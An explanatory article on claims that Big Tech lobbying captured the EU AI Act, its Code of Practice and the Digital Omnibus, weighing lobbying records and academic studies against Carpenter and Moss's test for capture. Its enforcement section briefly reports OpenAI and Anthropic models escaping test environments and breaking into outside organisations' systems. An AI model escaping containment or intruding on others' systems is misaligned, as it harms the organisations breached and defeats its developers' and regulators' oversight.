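# The claim that Big Tech lobbying captured AI regulation and the debate about AI safety

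## What the claim says and which rules it concerns

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and its requirements have taken effect in stages. Some of its most contested provisions concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which one company trains and many others adapt to their own uses. Since 2023, critics have accused large technology companies of turning these rules, and the public debate about AI safety, to their own advantage. They are alleging regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

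The claim covers two separate accusations. Campaign groups in Europe say that companies lobbied to weaken binding rules on their most capable models. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, says that large companies encourage fear of human extinction so that governments will impose rules too burdensome for open-source competitors, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The two accusations are easy to confuse because in both, large companies get the law they want, but they describe different conduct, and evidence for one often counts against the other.

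### Who makes the claims

Corporate Europe Observatory calls itself a research and campaign group and works to expose corporate influence on EU policy. According to its *Who we are*, it is funded by individual donations and foundation grants and refuses money from corporations and EU institutions. One of its funders in 2024 was Reset, whose stated aim is to stop Big Tech companies from profiting off public harm. LobbyControl is a German non-profit founded in 2005. According to its *About Us*, it had an income of about €2 million in 2024, mostly from members and individual donors, and took nothing from companies or public bodies. Both groups want tighter limits on corporate lobbying, so they interpret the documents they obtain as advocates, though this is no reason to doubt the documents themselves.

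Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), published that November while the law was still under negotiation, is the fullest early statement of their case. It alleges that Big Tech used privileged access to senior policymakers to block requirements for the most advanced models. Euronews (2025) reported that in April 2025 the two groups said companies had weakened the Code of Practice, which sets out how model providers can comply with the Act. In January 2026 they made a similar charge about the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital laws, in an analysis that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) publicised.

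Big Tech here means Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple. The campaign groups often treat OpenAI and Anthropic as extensions of Big Tech because OpenAI has a partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic has one with Amazon, though the two AI companies have their own interests and public positions.

Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research team since merged into Google's DeepMind, and teaches at Stanford, where he once taught Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. In October 2023, according to Business Insider, he told The Australian Financial Review that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of extinction. Five months earlier, Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war.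 Ng objected particularly to the idea that developers should need a licence, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he favoured "thoughtful regulation". He named no company in the remarks carried by Business Insider and SiliconANGLE.

### How the rules came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned some applications, put stricter rules on risky ones and left most alone. A model that could serve almost any purpose had no obvious place in that scheme, and the gap became obvious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Soon afterwards the Council, where national governments sit, proposed extending some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the text went further and proposed classing systems like ChatGPT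 as high-risk.

Parliament as a whole did not follow them. The position it adopted in June 2023 created a category for "foundation models", then the usual term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Article 28b would have required their providers to account to the authorities for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have had to tell users that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

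The text then went into trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a law. The talks stalled on 10 November 2023. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted a stricter regime for "high-impact" models, with adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. France, Germany and Italy refused and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) criticised this proposal for lacking outside checks and sanctions.

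Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a session of some 36 hours, and the three governments did not get their formula. The final Act puts binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of the most capable ones. This is hard to reconcile with Corporate Europe Observatory's statement only weeks before that Big Tech had "largely succeeded in preventing" requirements for foundation models. The group's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published before the trilogues, had credited a "lobby blitz" with getting Parliament and Council to postpone the whole question of general-purpose AI, but Parliament then took it up. *Coded for Privileged Access*, the group's 2025 report on the Code of Practice, makes the smaller and more defensible claim that companies watered down key obligations.

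Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the Code of Practice in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explained at the time. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

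### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers all general-purpose models. Article 53 of the Act requires providers to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

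The upper tier, under Article 55, covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must also assess and mitigate such risks, including possible loss of control over the model, and must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, and the Commission can designate other models on further criteria, as the European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines. The Act uses computation as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure in advance. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology changes.

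The European Commission said in its published answers on the Act that only a handful of companies developed models above the threshold. It put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros, based on an estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

The Code of Practice follows the same division. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the upper tier. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties and show by other means that it complies. The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral as signatories. It does not list Meta or Apple, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

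### What it takes to show capture

The modern theory starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Firms want things from the state that they cannot easily get in the market, and one of the most valuable is control over the entry of new rivals. Licensing provides that control, whereas a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it.

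Stigler supported this with correlations, one of which shows how such evidence can mislead. In the early 1930s, American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were shorter, which is where trucks competed with railways most directly. Stigler took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese give another explanation, which they take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there, and legislatures could have set the same limits without considering the railways.

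Carpenter and the historian David Moss used objections of this kind to develop a stricter definition. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) defines capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong; show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's; and show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

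Heavy spending, privileged access and a favourable result do not prove capture, even together. Companies lobby hardest when a law threatens them, so intense lobbying and a softened text will often occur together whether or not one caused the other. Proving capture also requires showing what legislators would have done if the companies had not lobbied. Documents that reveal a company's wishes do not show this either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer, Richard Olney, predicted that the new federal railway commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars quoted the letter for generations as proof of capture, though it records only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

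Each of the tests is hard to apply to the AI Act. One test is whether the rules became softer or stricter. The final rules on general-purpose models are softer than Parliament's ideas of March 2023 but stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which regulated uses and had no separate regime for such models. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the starting point, and choosing one needs a justification beyond a preference for more regulation.

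The public interest is harder still to identify. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online economics publication, that one can look for it in the statutes that legislatures have passed. That works tolerably well for the Code of Practice, because one can check whether the Code delivers what the Act requires. It does not help with the bargaining of 2023, when there was no Act yet, and it helps little with the Digital Omnibus, which proposes to change the Act itself. Carpenter and Moss also think that a weakening that passes through an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than one made by a regulator, which also makes the Code the better place to look for capture.

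The claim also raises the question of whether Big Tech caused France, Germany and Italy to change their position. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) called the turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying", but the group's own research contains a rival explanation. France hoped that Mistral would become a European answer to ChatGPT, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and argued publicly against the rules. *Verfassungsblog* attributed the three governments' stance to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The group replies, in effect, that the start-ups have close American ties, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt did invest in Mistral. But if France and Germany were motivated by national ambition for home-grown companies, industry may well have influenced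 the result without Google or Microsoft being the deciding factor.

None of this shows that the companies did not capture regulation. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard may miss real cases. They also argue that capture comes in degrees. In its weak form, lobbying reduces a rule's public benefit without eliminating it, so a weakened AI Act could still be better than none.

### Opposite predictions

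Carpenter and Moss distinguish two forms of capture that closely match the two accusations. In corrosive capture, firms make regulation less strict or less costly for themselves. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain regulation that keeps competitors out. If the campaign groups are right, the leading AI companies should be asking for fewer binding duties, narrower definitions and more self-assessment. If Ng is right, they should be asking for licences and other demanding requirements, and should be unhappy when legislators drop them.

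Industry's public conduct in Brussels fits the campaign groups' prediction better. In November 2023, with the trilogue deadlocked, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with other technology associations, objected that the proposed rules on foundation models were unclear in scope and failed to account for the technology's complexity. Firms trying to keep out newcomers would have had reason to welcome at least some of those rules. Carpenter and Moss offer a general reason to expect this pattern. An industry can unite behind lower costs for all firms, but an entry barrier divides it because some firms gain and others lose.

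The two-tier structure is also an odd barrier to entry, because its heaviest duties fall on the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs and may never apply to a small developer. Ng's worry still has some force, since those duties could burden a challenger that grows large enough to compete at the frontier, or one that releases a very large model openly. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that rules written for a specific technology tend to entrench the incumbents that help to shape them, and that general law on fraud, contract and injury is usually enough. Someone persuaded by the campaign groups will therefore want stricter rules and less access for lobbyists, while someone persuaded by Ng or Dickinson will want fewer rules specific to AI.

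One version of the claim reconciles the two by holding that companies endorse rules on distant dangers in general terms but resist specific binding duties. Campaign groups have come close to stating it. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken (2023) of Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that companies publicly called for regulation but in private fiercely resisted any regulation of foundation models. In *Byte by byte*, the group also held that talk of existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) was useful to the companies because it opened doors to senior politicians, let them signal virtue through voluntary commitments, and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

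This reconciled version shares Ng's suspicion of the warnings but rejects his explanation of their purpose. It holds that the warnings win companies goodwill and delay regulation, even if no barrier against competitors ever becomes law. This version can be made to fit almost any conduct, because it can treat support for regulation as posturing and opposition as lobbying. Supporting regulation in general while objecting to particular provisions does not by itself show bad faith, since a person can believe that AI is dangerous and still think a given clause is badly drafted. It would count against this version if a company privately asked for a binding duty that was burdensome to itself, or defended one when governments were ready to drop it.

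## Lobbying records on the EU AI Act and its implementation

Most of the evidence that companies weakened the AI Act comes from public registers of lobby meetings and from position papers that campaigners obtained, often under freedom of information laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl collected much of it.

### Meetings and money

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* uses meeting data that Parltrack, which collects the European Parliament's public records, had gathered by 12 October 2023. It counts a meeting as being about AI if the title or subject field mentions AI in any language. Members of the European Parliament had registered 277 such meetings in 2023, of which 185 (67%) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. About one in ten was with civil society. Industry's share was higher at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings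 on AI (87%) were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics.

The group later put industry's share of the Commission's meetings at 78% for all of 2023. The first count stopped before the end of the year, so both figures may be right, but the later one better reflects the full year.

"Industry" in these counts means every company and trade body, so the percentages are not Big Tech's share. They also lack a baseline, since companies will always lobby on a law that puts duties on them. Still, Google alone had ten AI meetings with commissioners and their staff, almost as many as all civil society organisations together. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reported an analysis from outside the campaign groups, by the Financial Times, which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with EU officials than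 any single European company.

Lobbying increased when Parliament considered stricter rules. MEPs registered 67 of their 277 meetings in March 2023, the month in which Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament then dropped the proposal, which Corporate Europe Observatory attributes to the lobbying. But Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, had publicly objected that the proposal would cover many activities that were not risky at all, and an MEP could reach that view without being lobbied.

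The technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying grew from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million by the group's latest count. Eydlin (2026), in *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen*, put total EU lobbying spending by companies and associations at €382 million in 2025, with technology and finance spending the most.

### What the companies asked for

In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper on the draft Act. Billy Perrigo of TIME magazine published the paper in June 2023. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. The paper's date shows that the demand to regulate uses instead of models was not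 just a reaction to Parliament's 2023 proposals.

Microsoft made the same argument to the Commission in March 2023, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. During the trilogues, Microsoft and Google sent position papers to national governments, and Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. The United States government also suggested edits, including one that would have required the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

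The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, granted some of these demands and refused others.

| Demand | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on uses of AI, not on models (OpenAI, Microsoft) | Articles 53 and 55 put duties on the providers of the models themselves. | Lost |
| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but lets providers do both themselves. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts for its own evaluations. | Mostly won |
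| Remove disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a public summary of all training content. | Lost |
| Avoid reporting environmental impact (Google, Meta; Microsoft preferred "energy efficiency") | Annex XI requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which authorities can ask to see. It does not cover water use or other effects. | Partly won |
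| Exempt models not placed on the market (Microsoft) | Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. | Mostly won |

Companies failed to prevent the regulation of AI models, but they had more success in influencing who checks the models and when. They did not keep chatbots out of the transparency rules. Microsoft wanted those rules to cover only images, audio and video, and Google wanted them to cover only deepfakes. Article 50 nevertheless requires providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system and to mark generated text as artificial.

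The companies did not always want the same rules. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft told governments that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Four days later it became public that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, so Microsoft evidently had inside information. Within days, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. Neither company got its way, since the Act has both the tier and lighter duties for other models. Microsoft's position fits badly with Ng's theory that incumbents want rules that burden small competitors, because the duties it asked for would have fallen on its own partner, OpenAI, and spared smaller developers.

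### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the national champions

Shortly before Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave a different account of who had been decisive. In *Trojan horses*, the group wrote that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had lobbied hard but that two European start-ups had "tipped the scales".

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had access to senior officials. Mistral, a company of 22 people, met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months after its founding. Its representatives also dined with President Emmanuel Macron and Stanislas Polu, founder of another French AI company, Dust. Polu wrote afterwards that the top level of the French state had made an announcement based on what he had told it a week earlier. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In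 its lobby papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government took the same position.

The title *Trojan horses* implies that the start-ups were working for American companies. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two had been planning it during the negotiations. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. These questions are reasonable, but they are not evidence that Mistral was a front. Bertuzzi also reported that American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work", but this could equally mean that their interests happened to coincide.

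*Trojan horses* also adds to the evidence for the rival explanation, that France and Germany wanted national champions. Cédric O called for more regulation of AI in 2022, when he was France's digital minister and Mistral did not yet exist. By 2023 he held shares in Mistral and opposed the rules. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings began, the German economics ministry recommended in an internal memo that it make itself visible in AI.

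The outcome is also consistent with a government protecting a domestic start-up. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and his counterpart at Aleph Alpha was content too. According to the group, the only model then above the threshold for the heavier duties was OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a government would be pleased to see an American rival burdened, but Microsoft had less reason to be pleased because it had a partnership with OpenAI.

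This makes it less likely that Big Tech played the deciding role. It does not rule out industry influence, because the governments learned what their national champions wanted from the companies themselves, and it does not show what ministers privately intended. European companies have continued to lobby for themselves. *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (Stan, 2026) reported that Mistral had joined Airbus, SAP, Siemens and others to press the EU to cut rules faster and build European champions.

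### The Code of Practice

After the Act became law, lobbying moved to the Code of Practice. The companies it would govern had their own workshops with the chairs drafting it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could attend only larger meetings. They submitted written questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Google still complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers.

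The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that everyone had used the same channels and had an equal chance to take part, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The Commission had a better defence in Article 56 of the Act, which lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up codes and gives civil society a supporting role. The law therefore allowed some of the imbalance, but it does not explain a later complaint. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no documents for this claim.

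The change that most clearly matched a lobbying demand concerned discrimination. The second draft listed systemic risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess, and additional risks that they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft asked governments, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the third draft did so. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven MEPs who had worked on the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

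The drafters could have had a legal reason for the change. Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the Act did not require the change.

The final Code kept most of it. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives non-discrimination as an example. A company must therefore consider whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, though it can conclude that the model does not.

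The copyright measures changed less consistently. The second draft would have required due diligence on datasets obtained from others, the third asked for "reasonable efforts" to gather information about them, and the final text dropped the measure. But the final Code strengthened the measure on infringing output, replacing the third draft's "reasonable efforts" with a commitment to appropriate technical safeguards.

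Companies could pressure the drafters by threatening not to sign, since a code without signatures would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign, and it didn't, but most other leading developers did. Meta's refusal suggests that the concessions fell short of what it wanted, though it could also have been a gesture towards the Trump administration, which opposed the Code.

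In June 2025 the two campaign groups took another complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports their allegation that two consultancies supporting the AI Office had a commercial interest in the rules. One of them, Wavestone, helped companies deploy Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. According to insiders who spoke to the groups, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which would give them some influence over the text but not control of it. No decision on the complaint appears to have been published. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes the three AI inquiries that the Ombudsman had open in spring 2026, none of which concerned the consultants.

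One of those inquiries bears more directly on capture because it concerns whether the Code requires less than the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP, had complained that the Code excuses providers from reporting energy data they lack. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry in February 2026. If the complaint is right, companies obtained through the Code some of the concessions on environmental reporting that they had failed to get in the Act.

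### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus gave companies a chance to change the law itself. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares eight of the Commission's proposed changes with industry lobby papers. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight as closely matching the positions of technology companies and their associations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed the eighth, on automated decisions, mostly to insurers.

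Only three of the eight changes concern the AI Act, and the rest concern privacy law. Some changes also match the lobbying requests more closely than others. DOT Europe, a technology association, asked that companies no longer have to register their own systems if they judge them not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed exactly that. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests to see their personal data if these required "disproportionate effort", while the Commission proposed that companies could refuse requests that abused the right to see this data. Both tests would help Google, but they are different, and the German government had also lobbied for a restriction.

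Starting a comparison from the Commission's proposals also leaves out the industry demands it rejected. Meta wanted the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, and the trade association DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether. The Commission proposed neither. A full test would list all the industry's demands and count how many succeeded.

Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited them to respond, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association declined to comment. Several other companies and associations rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, but they were mainly responding to a separate report on consumer law. The Commission publicly argued that the package would "save billions for businesses and boost innovation". The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and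 AI Omnibus* questions why deregulation would mainly help European businesses when foreign technology companies dominate the market, and criticises the Commission for skipping a proper impact assessment.

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI part in June 2026. It postpones the rules for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Industry had asked for such a delay. It also adds restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The changes did not satisfy critics of regulation such as Raposo (2026), who called them more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that the Act still demands too much.

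The privacy part is not yet law, and its progress depends heavily on governments. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes how member states led by Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, began removing the Commission's proposals early in 2026. In March a worried Meta lobbyist emailed a Danish official asking to discuss the removals. By October, with Ireland in the chair and Germany in support, the Council had restored many of the proposals. LobbyControl attributes the reversal to a huge lobbying campaign. But companies were already lobbying when the Council began removing the proposals, so lobbying alone cannot explain why it changed course.

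### Enforcement since August 2026

The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so the Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule and can now fine providers up to 3% of their yearly sales.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of outside organisations. An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

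On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A regulator that served only the industry's interests would probably not go this far, although the Commission has not yet announced a formal case or a fine.

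The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the incidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) puts outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under the Act's recitals, providers of the most capable models should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which helps the Commission's case. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside the laboratory, and it is not clear that an escape qualifies.

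The Act excludes testing before release, which may now protect OpenAI. Microsoft asked in its 2023 trilogue papers to exempt models that were not on the market, but the exclusion began earlier. Parliament had already excluded such testing of AI systems in its text of June 2023, and the Council had excluded research and development in December 2022. Earlier lobbying might still have played a part. The order of events fits the groups' account much better for discrimination in the Code, because Google and Microsoft asked for a specific change and the next draft contained it. Even there, the records show the companies' access, their demand and the matching text, but only the drafters' own notes or testimony could show why they made the change.

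## Academic studies of industry influence on AI rules

Academic researchers have looked for industry influence in news coverage, in interviews with experts, and in the documents that companies and other groups submit to regulators. Most are more cautious than the campaign groups about claiming causation. Their caution is justified, since no peer-reviewed study appears to have measured how far lobbying changed the AI Act.

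### News coverage

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which companies can capture regulation, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They use "Big AI" to mean Big Tech and Nvidia together with newer developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
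| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking industry jobs or owning shares in companies they regulate |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in closed consortia, organising small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hyping AI, complaining of unfair rules |

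The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection of articles about capture that experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI Act trilogues and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

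The two most common categories were "epistemic and discourse influence" and "elusion of law". Elusion of law includes alleged breaches of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, and counting these as capture stretches the term. A company that breaks a privacy law has not turned the law to its own advantage, and a regulator that fines it is doing its job. "Playing victim", one of the ten mechanisms under epistemic and discourse influence, is similarly too broad, because it covers any industry complaint that rules are unfair, whether or not they are.

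Birhane and colleagues also found arguments accompanying these mechanisms in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 narratives. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%), followed by appeals to national interest and to competitiveness. None of the 11 narratives is about safety or existential risk, even though one of the three periods included the British AI safety summit. Safety appears only in the definition of "ethics washing", in which companies pose as guardians of ethics or safety without acting accordingly.

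This is some evidence against the idea that companies mainly use warnings of catastrophe to get the rules they want. It is weak because the researchers were looking for arguments that justify capture, and nearly all the ones they found oppose regulation. Someone looking for such arguments could easily miss a company's call for stricter rules or classify it as hype.

The coding was not very reliable. Two researchers read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They had at least one mechanism in common for 44 and none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label that one of them thought lacked evidence. One researcher, for example, had classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. Discussion removed such mistakes, but a different pair of researchers might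 well have agreed on different labels.

The results also depended heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports (about two articles). For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The experts looked for articles about capture, so their lobbying figure is bound to be high. But the Reuters figure is no better a measure of lobbying, since news agencies rarely report routine meetings, and MEPs alone registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two to about three in early 2025, which could mean that companies were doing more or that Reuters was reporting more of what they did.

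Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the paper "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that their results do not show any effect on regulation. They nevertheless call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and in a public summary they describe Big AI's control of regulation as a "significant threat to rule of law". The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for, but its 249 instances can't support such a strong conclusion.

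### Expert interviews

Interviews can reveal kinds of influence that don't appear in news reports or lobby registers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts what outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy there, and how.

Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, or direct participation in policymaking. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, for example through funding, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people they look up to. Lobby registers record some advocacy but almost none of the rest, so a regulator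 could publish every meeting and still leave most of these forms of influence undisclosed.

The numbers measure how many experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how much difference it made. Experts can see a company promoting an issue, but they can't observe whether officials would have taken it up anyway, perhaps because of ChatGPT's popularity or voters' worries. Experts also read the same news and campaign reports as everyone else, so their agreement with those reports is only partly independent confirmation.

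The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. The first two fit the campaign groups' accusation. The third could include rules that favour incumbents, so the interviews are compatible with Ng's account, but barriers to entry were evidently not the experts' main concern.

In *Platform lobbying*, Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) used documents obtained through freedom of information requests to study how online platforms tried to influence the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on content moderation. Such documents are firmer evidence than opinions of what companies did but, like the lobbying records on the AI Act, they do not establish why legislators agreed.

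### Submissions to regulators

Public consultations let researchers compare how companies and other groups answer the same questions. The European Commission held one on regulating AI in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and others based in the EU.

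All types of group expressed concern about AI and supported some mandatory requirements. But businesses were significantly less concerned than the others and more in favour of lax regulation. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which fits the later resistance of France and Germany to binding rules on foundation models. Businesses also asked openly for light rules, which counts somewhat against the charge that they support regulation in public and resist it only in private.

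The study can't test Ng's claim because it combines AI developers with businesses of every other kind. A bank that uses AI may want different rules from a company that builds it, and Tallberg and colleagues note that leading developers may differ from other businesses. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about general-purpose models. American submissions show similar divisions within industry. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a study of responses to the US government's consultation on its AI Action Plan, found that the private sector broadly favoured light-touch regulation but was "far from monolithic".

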